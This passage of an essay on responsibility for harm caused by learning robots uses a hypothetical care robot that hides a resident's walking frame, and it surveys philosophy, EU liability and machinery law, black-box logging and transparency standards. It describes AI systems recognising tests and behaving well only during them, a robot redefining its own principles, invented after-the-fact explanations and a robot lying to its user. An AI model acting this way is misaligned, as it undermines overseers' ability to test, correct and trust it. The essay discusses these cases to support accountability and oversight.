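3. The commander is not responsible, because the orders do not fully determine what the weapon attacks.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Using such weapons is therefore unjust.

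Sparrow also considers a weapon that could suffer in a way that mattered morally. An army could punish it, but sending it to war would risk another being of moral importance, which using robots was meant to avoid. Matthias and Sparrow agree that there is a responsibility gap, but Matthias thinks we will use the machines anyway, while Sparrow thinks we should not.

The claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do could be about a particular action or a general kind of action. Nobody could have predicted that the robot would move this frame on this night, but anyone who knew that staff rewarded it for clear floors could have predicted that it might eventually remove something a resident needed. Blame normally requires only the second kind of foresight. For example, someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park can be blamed when it bites a child, even if they couldn't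 have known which child it would bite.

The legal half of Matthias's conclusion is also too strong, since courts can make a manufacturer pay without asking whether it could have predicted the harm. If there is a responsibility gap, it concerns blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a version of the argument that is easier to defend: the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

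### Replies to the argument

One reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine. The care home chose to leave frail people alone at night with a robot that was still learning, even though it did not choose to have the frame moved. The Gradient's article discusses Stephen Kershnar's version of this reply, which suggests holding whoever deploys an autonomous weapon accountable for what it does. The article objects that being able to name someone does not show that the person deserves blame.

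The objection is right about an operator who took every reasonable precaution, but it is weak when applied to a care home that halved its night staff without checking what the robot did after dark. Even then, the home is to blame for a careless decision, which would have been just as careless if nobody had fallen.

A person could also accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, agrees with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but argues that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever the robots do. The director of a care home could do the same before the robot arrived. The director would then be accountable to the resident, and would have to answer her questions and perhaps resign. But the gap in blame would remain, because the director would not be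 guilty of moving the frame, just as a parent who offers to pay for a broken window is not the one who threw the ball.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already distribute responsibility among many people through the chain of command. This seems right for armies, where a superior can give orders to everyone below. But the companies behind a care robot have only contracts with one another. The model supplier may never have heard of the care home, and the home has no power to tell the supplier what to test.

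Some responsibility gaps may do no harm. According to The Gradient's article, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that autonomous weapons are engineered products, for which we accept a certain risk of failure. If engineers properly build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, and the worst rain in 1,000 years destroys it, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow autonomous weapons if they endangered civilians less than an all-human army would and if the risk was as low as technology allowed.

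The article objects that the same reasoning would excuse a human war criminal who came from an unusually well-trained battalion. That is a good objection for soldiers, who choose whether to commit a crime, but not for the tidying robot, which is much more like the bridge. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly concludes that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Elderly people also fall in homes without robots, and often nobody is at fault. But the comparison with the bridge helps the robot maker only if it met its obligation to keep the risk low, and a maker that never tested what the robot would do with a walking frame did not.

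### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries, by contrast, that people will find someone to blame too easily. In a 2019 paper, Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and it handed over control when flying by hand was hardest.

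The nurse is in a similar position. Because the robot sent her sixty messages, she was almost certain to miss the one that mattered. But the records show that the robot informed her and that she did nothing, so an investigator could easily conclude that staff failed to respond to an alert. If the care home calls this arrangement human oversight, it has made her responsible for something she can't control.

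Elish's worry is compatible with the responsibility gap, because a person in the crumple zone can receive blame even when no one deserves it. The gap may even lead to such misplaced blame. According to The Gradient's article, John Danaher predicts that people who want to punish someone for a harm will find it unsatisfying to punish a robot, and may look for a scapegoat. Danaher has programmers and manufacturers in mind, but a night nurse might be an easier target, being closer to the harm and having less legal protection.

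A 2023 paper by David Widder and Dawn Nafus helps explain why blame may not reach developers earlier in the supply chain. They interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask developers to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers often thought this was outside their power or their job, and that people earlier or later in the chain should deal with it. Developers build modern systems from ready-made parts, so someone who makes a general-purpose part can honestly say they don't know what it will be used for, while someone who uses it can assume its maker has checked it.

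Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is across the industry, but the reasoning they describe would fit the accident very well. The model supplier would expect the robot maker to test household tasks, the robot maker would expect the care home to supervise, and the care home would expect the nurse to read her messages. Each expectation is fairly reasonable, but together they leave nobody checking what happens to walking frames. According to The Irish Times, by 2023 Matthias was arguing that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, a remedy better suited to a gap caused by corporate power than to one caused by unpredictable machines.

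### Whether a machine could be responsible itself

A moral agent is a being that can itself be held responsible for what it does. A robot with every capacity that Malle and Scheutz list as part of moral competence might still not be a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about what it would lack.

Gudmunsen's account is among those more open to machines being moral agents. It requires a moral agent to have intentional states, such as beliefs and goals, to respond adequately to moral reasons, and to be autonomous, but not to be conscious. The argument is that people judge competently which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious, so they are apparently not looking for consciousness. One could reply that a condition may be real even if it is hard to check, as gold had an atomic number before anyone could measure it. Still, the argument somewhat weakens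 the case for refusing to hold a machine responsible solely because nobody can prove that it feels anything, however well it understands the wrong it has done.

Gudmunsen nevertheless concludes that no existing machine is a moral agent. A machine that takes its moral views from its designers is deferring to them, and designed systems are generally not autonomous. Parents also shape their children's values, so the account needs a principled distinction between design and upbringing. Gudmunsen allows that some kinds of design might leave a machine autonomous, but thinks letting artificial agents evolve is more promising.

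In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a full member of society needs two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine without feelings could in principle be a person. They also argue that requiring sentience would impose a contested theory of the mind on citizens who can reasonably reject it. They do not think current systems have the two powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless someone deliberately builds them in.

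Their argument concerns what we would owe such a machine, rather than whether we could blame it. But a machine with a real sense of justice could understand why taking the frame wronged the resident and could want to make amends, so there would be a much stronger case for blaming it than for blaming any present robot. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar warn against simply giving artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities as humans, partly because their identity works differently. That difference would make it harder to assign blame. If the maker had copied the robot's software into a thousand other bodies since the accident, it would be unclear whether all of them, or only the one in the care home, had something to apologise for.

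The Gradient's article goes further and argues that people could have reason to punish future robots. Such a robot would have "machine guilt", which represents how serious a wrong was and changes how the robot judges similar actions later. Like Ronald Arkin's module for military robots, machine guilt need not involve any feeling. People blame one another partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. If a robot can do wrong, recognise this when people criticise it, and tell them how it is changing, then blaming it serves these purposes, and the robot deserves the blame.

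The article admits that punishment, strictly speaking, requires harm, so it proposes something similar for robots, such as disabling one in a way that expresses condemnation. Pain is useful in human punishment mainly because it helps people improve, and it is better if a robot can improve without it. This is a strong reply to Sparrow, but it makes punishment look unnecessary. If criticism alone can correct the robot, disabling it adds little, and the article concedes that designers could build robots that never need punishing. The manufacturer can also correct every robot of the same model at once, whether or not any of them feels guilty, and most people would call that repair rather than punishment.

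On the opposing view, an agent is accountable only if blame matters to it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment means taking a position among others who can challenge and sanction you, and bearing the consequences when they stop accepting your word. A language model can produce the words "I promise to leave the frame by your bed", but it loses nothing if it breaks the promise. Fenoglio thinks greater ability would not change this, because having something to lose depends on the machine's position among people. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

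Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders take the contrary view that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. The dispute depends on whether something counts as a sanction if its target does not care about it. It does if the purpose is to change behaviour. But the resident may want whoever hurt her to be sorry, and deleting a program would probably mean little more to her than scrapping a faulty lift.

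On all of these accounts, no machine now on the market is responsible for what it does, but they differ on whether future machines could be. Even if a future robot did deserve blame, this would not excuse the companies behind it, because one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. For example, when a care home employee steals from a resident, the employee is guilty, but the home may also be at fault for hiring a known thief.

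### The EU's new product liability rules

The resident's right to compensation does not depend on settling any of this. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules for products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in May 2026), while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

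Member states must have their own laws in force by 9 December, but many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had drafts. It found no publicly known progress in five, including Spain. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may at first have to rely on the old rules.

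The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias thought that unpredictability excused the maker, but the directive treats it as a risk that the maker takes on by selling the product.

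A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, still under its control. Being able to send updates counts as control. The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard for the robot maker, given the published findings about mobility aids. States may also exclude this defence, and Finland has long excluded it and will continue to do so.

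If learning substantially changes a robot, the recitals treat the robot as newly supplied when the change occurs. The usual ten-year limit on claims then starts again, which matters for a robot that stays in someone's home for many years.

The resident could claim the full amount from the robot maker, or from the model supplier if a defect in the model made the robot defective. The supplier would not be liable if it showed that the fault lay in the robot's design, such as how the maker let the robot learn from staff. If a volunteer project had released the model free of charge and outside any business, only the robot maker would have to pay. The care home would count as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control and then put it back into service. Thanking the robot for clear floors presumably would not count as a substantial modification, because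 the maker designed the robot to learn that way.

The nurse's missed message also does not reduce what the maker owes, because a third party's fault does not affect the injured person's claim. The directive therefore keeps the nurse from becoming a crumple zone for compensation, although the home could still dismiss her. The resident's own fault could reduce her claim, but asking for a tidy room would hardly count as fault.

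She would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They presume a defect if the company refuses or the robot lacks a legally required log. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data files. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim. A robot's maker would therefore owe nothing under these rules if the robot told a visitor about its user's diagnosis or always served a Romani resident last, though other laws might apply.

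In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over AI liability in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. For now, someone whose privacy a robot violates must rely on data protection law, and a woman whose robot lies to her about a friend's call may have no legal claim against anyone.

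## What accountability requires of design and operation

A woman who breaks her hip because a robot put away her walking frame may want not only compensation but also to know why the robot took the frame and whether it will do so again. Nobody can tell her unless its makers prepared for such questions before selling it, so accountability places demands on the machine as well as on the companies behind it. Arnold and Scheutz derive several of these demands from the weaknesses of the emergency stop. The need for outside records and prompt disclosure comes from other work and from recent incidents.

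### Foresight and fixed principles

If an emergency stop comes too late, the robot, or software that supervises it, must predict what an action will lead to and compare the result with its principles before the robot acts. A list of forbidden movements is not enough. Folding a walking frame is a harmless movement, and only a system that predicts that the resident will reach for the frame at night can recognise the danger. A robot that repeats whatever people have thanked it for does not meet the requirement either.

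Arnold and Scheutz admit they have no method yet for harms that take a long time to appear. They also haven't worked out how to treat a machine that helps another system do wrong or merely lets it happen. For example, a robot might leave the frame alone but mark it as clutter on a map that a second robot uses.

Comparing a robot's actions with its principles achieves little if the robot can change the principles. Arnold and Scheutz want to prevent the robot's learning from altering them, so that only outside overseers can revise them. They want to protect the interpretation of the principles in the same way. In their example, a house-cleaning robot finds that concern for a child's pain slows it down. The robot must not be able to solve the problem by changing what it counts as a child, as pain or as a justified exception.

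The care-home robot could have caused the accident even while following a rule against removing things that residents need, if it had learned from the staff's thanks to treat a frame beside a bed as clutter. A maker that lets thanks change what the robot counts as clutter also lets the robot's learning change what the rule protects, even if nobody can edit the rule's wording.

The robot may still learn where each resident likes her slippers, provided this learning cannot change the list of things it must leave within reach. But a person has to keep the list up to date. If a resident returns from hospital with an oxygen machine and nobody adds it to the list, the robot may put that away as well.

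### Verification and its limit

Arnold and Scheutz would rather verify a machine than test its behaviour. A test shows only what the robot did in the situations the testers chose. Verification uses the design to show what the robot will do in every situation the design covers. If a decision depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are just over a million possible combinations. Running 1,000 tests covers about one in a thousand of them, while a verification tool can cover them all. This is how such a tool found that an unlucky timing of a fall and an errand would have made the ALMI robot call for help a minute late.

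A requirement can be verified only after someone states it formally. "Call within four minutes" is easy to express in logic, but for "Do not humiliate her", somebody must first decide which observable events count as humiliation, and the proof then covers only those events. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes verification ("is this system right?") from validation ("is this the right system?"), and a robot can pass verification while following a rule that no decent carer would accept.

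AI is making it easier to verify requirements that people can state exactly. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. The proofs do not cover moral conduct.

Formal verification is relevant to care robots because preventing a robot from changing its own principles is partly a security problem. An engineer can state exactly that the learning software must never write to the memory that holds the rules, and can then try to prove that it never will. Engineers have no comparable way to prove that the robot will judge sensibly what counts as clutter. If the robot uses a language model, no one can yet predict from the model's design how it will behave in a kitchen, so engineers can verify the checks around the model but have to test the model itself.

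### Tests that continue after the sale

The demand for continued testing means that one inspection before years of use is not enough. Where verification is impossible, Arnold and Scheutz propose regularly testing the system in simulated situations while it is in use. The system should not be able to recognise the tests, or it could behave well only during them, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often identify situations as possible tests. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct in use.

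A test also has to be as hard as the situation it represents. A robot that leaves the frame alone in a bright room, with the resident sitting beside it, has shown little about what it will do in the dark while she sleeps. Some tests should be run after particular events rather than on a schedule, such as when the supplier replaces the language model or a resident's health changes. Arnold and Scheutz leave open who should write the tests and judge the results. The maker knows the robot best but also gains most from a pass, which is a good reason to involve someone else.

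### Reasons that were part of the decision

The reasons a robot gives for its actions should be "accessible, genuine parts of the computation by which the system decides", according to Arnold and Scheutz. This rules out a separate program that invents a plausible explanation afterwards. Suppose the resident finds her frame behind the door one morning, before any accident, and asks why. A language model could answer that the robot moved it to stop her tripping. If the robot really moved it because staff had thanked it for clear floors, the answer would reassure her, but the robot could move the frame again for the same reason.

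An examiner can check a robot's explanation of its action by changing the facts cited in it. A robot that moved a frame to prevent trips should leave it alone when it stands against the wall, where nobody could trip over it. If the robot still moves it, the stated reason was at best part of the real one. Checking is easier when the robot chooses its actions by written rules, because the software can record which rule it applied. If a language model chooses the actions, the examiner has to run many such comparisons, and they provide evidence but not proof.

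Even a true explanation can do harm if it makes people too confident. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to trust an AI model more than they should. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues warn against taking a robot's own account at face value and want investigators to compare it with what witnesses and experts say.

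### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it unethical to deploy a robot without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard under which the box can store sensor readings, motor commands, the positions the motors reached, typed commands and replies, sound clips, camera images, and the robot's decisions with its reasons. Data travel only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

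The draft requires every box to hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. It requires little else. In the records of what the robot does, only the times and some technical fields are compulsory, while the decision and its reason are optional. That suits a format meant for many kinds of robot, but a maker could comply without recording what the robot decided or why.

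How far back the log goes also matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. A day's data would show that the care-home robot folded the frame, but not that it had learned to do so from weeks of being thanked. A robot that learns from people also needs a much longer record of what it has learned and from whom.

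### What mock investigations found

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the use of the box with a fictional accident in which a woman called Rose slips off a chair while reaching into a kitchen cupboard. Her robot should call for help after a fall, but a neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and its own sensors were producing faulty data. A cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot with disinfectant, which has almost certainly damaged it.

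The robot had detected the lost connection and asked aloud for help, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause her fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend adding a backup connection and having the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose. With only the log, they would have found the faulty sensors but not the disinfectant.

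In April 2022 the researchers staged this accident in Bristol with a Pepper robot and volunteers. Two investigators who did not know the plot inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the log. Winfield (2022) reports in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although some testimony was unreliable. The project's website, RoboTIPS, records the same result for a full version that July, investigated by one expert in accident investigation and another in robot safety.

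A later exercise shows what happens when data are missing. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged scuffle between two warehouse workers, one wearing a powered suit that strengthens the arms. The other worker fell, and the wearer later dropped a box on his own face. Every reading in the log went to zero at that moment, clear evidence that the suit had lost power.

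The investigators were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague. But a real, unplanned fault had stopped the box from recording the signals from his muscles, which left open the question that mattered most for blame.

These exercises are encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers who developed the box also planned the accidents, so the results show that a log can help investigators, but not how often it would reveal an unknown cause in a real home. Arnold and Scheutz object that a black box lets people examine decisions only after the machine has made them. That is true of an accident investigation, but staff can also read the log before anyone gets hurt. If the robot had moved walking frames on ten earlier nights without a fall, a weekly review could have revealed the pattern.

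Reading the log that often makes the privacy objection stronger. A box that stores sound and pictures from a bedroom is a surveillance device, whatever its purpose. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the black box but says research must still settle what it should record, for how long, and how to keep the data private. Storing decisions without images would help, but an investigator might then be unable to tell whether the frame was misidentified as a folding chair. Even a list of times shows when a resident gets up at night. A reasonable compromise would be to let staff review the decisions and to store the images encrypted for a short period, to be opened only after an accident or a complaint.

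Learning from an accident can also conflict with assigning blame for it. Winfield and colleagues point out that aviation separates the two so that people can speak openly to investigators. A night nurse who expects her employer to use the log against her has a reason to say as little as possible. But the injured resident needs evidence for her claim, and a complete separation would protect the nurse by keeping that evidence from the resident.

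### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, makes transparency something an inspector can check. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group that needs information: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table simplifies the draft standard's levels for robots, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues describe them.

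| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive simulation or visual guide | A log records sensor readings, commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a recognised standard and includes important decisions |
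| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if …?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes those below it, while a designer may choose among the levels for users. The fourth level for users is especially useful because people can check the robot's answers before anything goes wrong. A resident could ask what the robot would do if she left her frame by the bed, and staff could then leave one there to see whether the robot does what it said.

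A system complies with the draft if it reaches the first level for even one group, so a robot with only a good manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore call it misleading to say only that a system is "compliant", and want makers to state the level it reaches for each group. In their example of a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes, the third level is enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, the robot that learned to put away walking frames needs at least the fourth level.

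### Disclosing failures

A log is useful only if its owner reads it and discloses what it contains. Accountability also requires the disclosure to be prompt, which rules out a delay like Anthropic's after the false police tip.

The information must also reach someone who can act on it. Rose's robot disclosed its fault at once, but to the wrong person. The care-home robot sent its message to the right person, the nurse, but it was one of dozens she received. A useful system would send her only the few messages that need attention before morning. How quickly a warning must arrive depends on the failure. A missing walking frame calls for a warning within minutes, while a maker that discovers the habit in one home should alert every other home with the same robot within a day or so.

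### What EU law requires

A care robot with a moving arm will usually count as machinery in EU law. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would also have applied directly to many AI safety systems in machines, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 changed this. According to the law firm Freshfields, AI in machinery now falls outside the direct scope of those rules, while AI in medical devices and toys stays within it. A robot that monitors an illness may therefore face different rules from one that fetches pans.

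The Machinery Regulation already requires a maker's risk assessment to cover hazards from behaviour that the maker can foresee the machine developing. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely, and the machine must communicate what it is going to do and why.

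The European Commission must add AI-specific requirements to the regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, lists the parts of the AI Act the Commission must carry over and gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which they should apply. They include managing risk throughout the system's life, keeping automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Under the AI Act, human oversight means that a person can understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it, and knows the danger of relying on it too much.

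Under the AI Act, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or an essential service, must comply with the Act's high-risk rules from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical devices and other products still directly under those rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

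### Where the law falls short

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the wait until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver find out why. Makers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. Their example slightly overstates the gap. If the braking system counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require a record of its decisions from January 2027. But the regulation requires that record only to let authorities check whether the machine complies, so the driver may still never see it.

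The table compares the demands with the law for a care robot that counts as machinery, including the requirements due by August 2028.

| Demand | What the law requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee actions and compare them with principles | The maker assesses foreseeable hazards | The robot need not examine each action itself |
| Keep principles out of the robot's reach | The robot stays within its task, and people can correct it | Nothing specific protects the meaning of words such as "clutter" |
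| Test throughout use | The maker monitors the robot after sale | The robot may be able to recognise the tests |
| Give genuine reasons | The robot communicates what it will do and why, where relevant | Nobody has to check that the reason is the real one |
| Keep records that outsiders can inspect | The robot logs safety-related decisions | The resident has no general right to see the log |
| Disclose failures promptly | The maker reports serious incidents to the authorities | Lesser wrongs, and a direct report to the person harmed |

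The gap in records could matter most to the woman with the broken hip, because a court can't order the maker to disclose a log that was never kept. The existing duty to log decisions covers software that performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot's arm before it hits someone. Deciding where to put a walking frame is housework, so the law may not require a record of it until the AI Act's broader logging duty carries over, and perhaps not even then if the Commission defines the duty narrowly.

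The parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over also leave a gap for the care home. They bind makers but omit the article that requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with enough support. The home could therefore halve its night staff without breaking that rule, although employment and care law might still prevent it.

The new requirements will also be health and safety requirements, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so it is uncertain how far they will cover privacy or discrimination. A robot that lies about a friend's phone call would probably break none of them. Machinery law can reasonably concentrate on injuries, since an inspector can hardly certify that a robot will be honest in every conversation. A requirement to log what the robot told its user, and on whose instructions,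 would be much easier to check.

Without waiting for legislation, a care home can refuse to buy a robot that does not log the reasons for its decisions, and its contract can require the maker to report faults within a day and let an outside examiner run tests. But such a contract gives rights to the home, not necessarily to the resident. She would still need the home to promise that, if the robot harms or deceives her, someone will show her the relevant part of the log and explain it.
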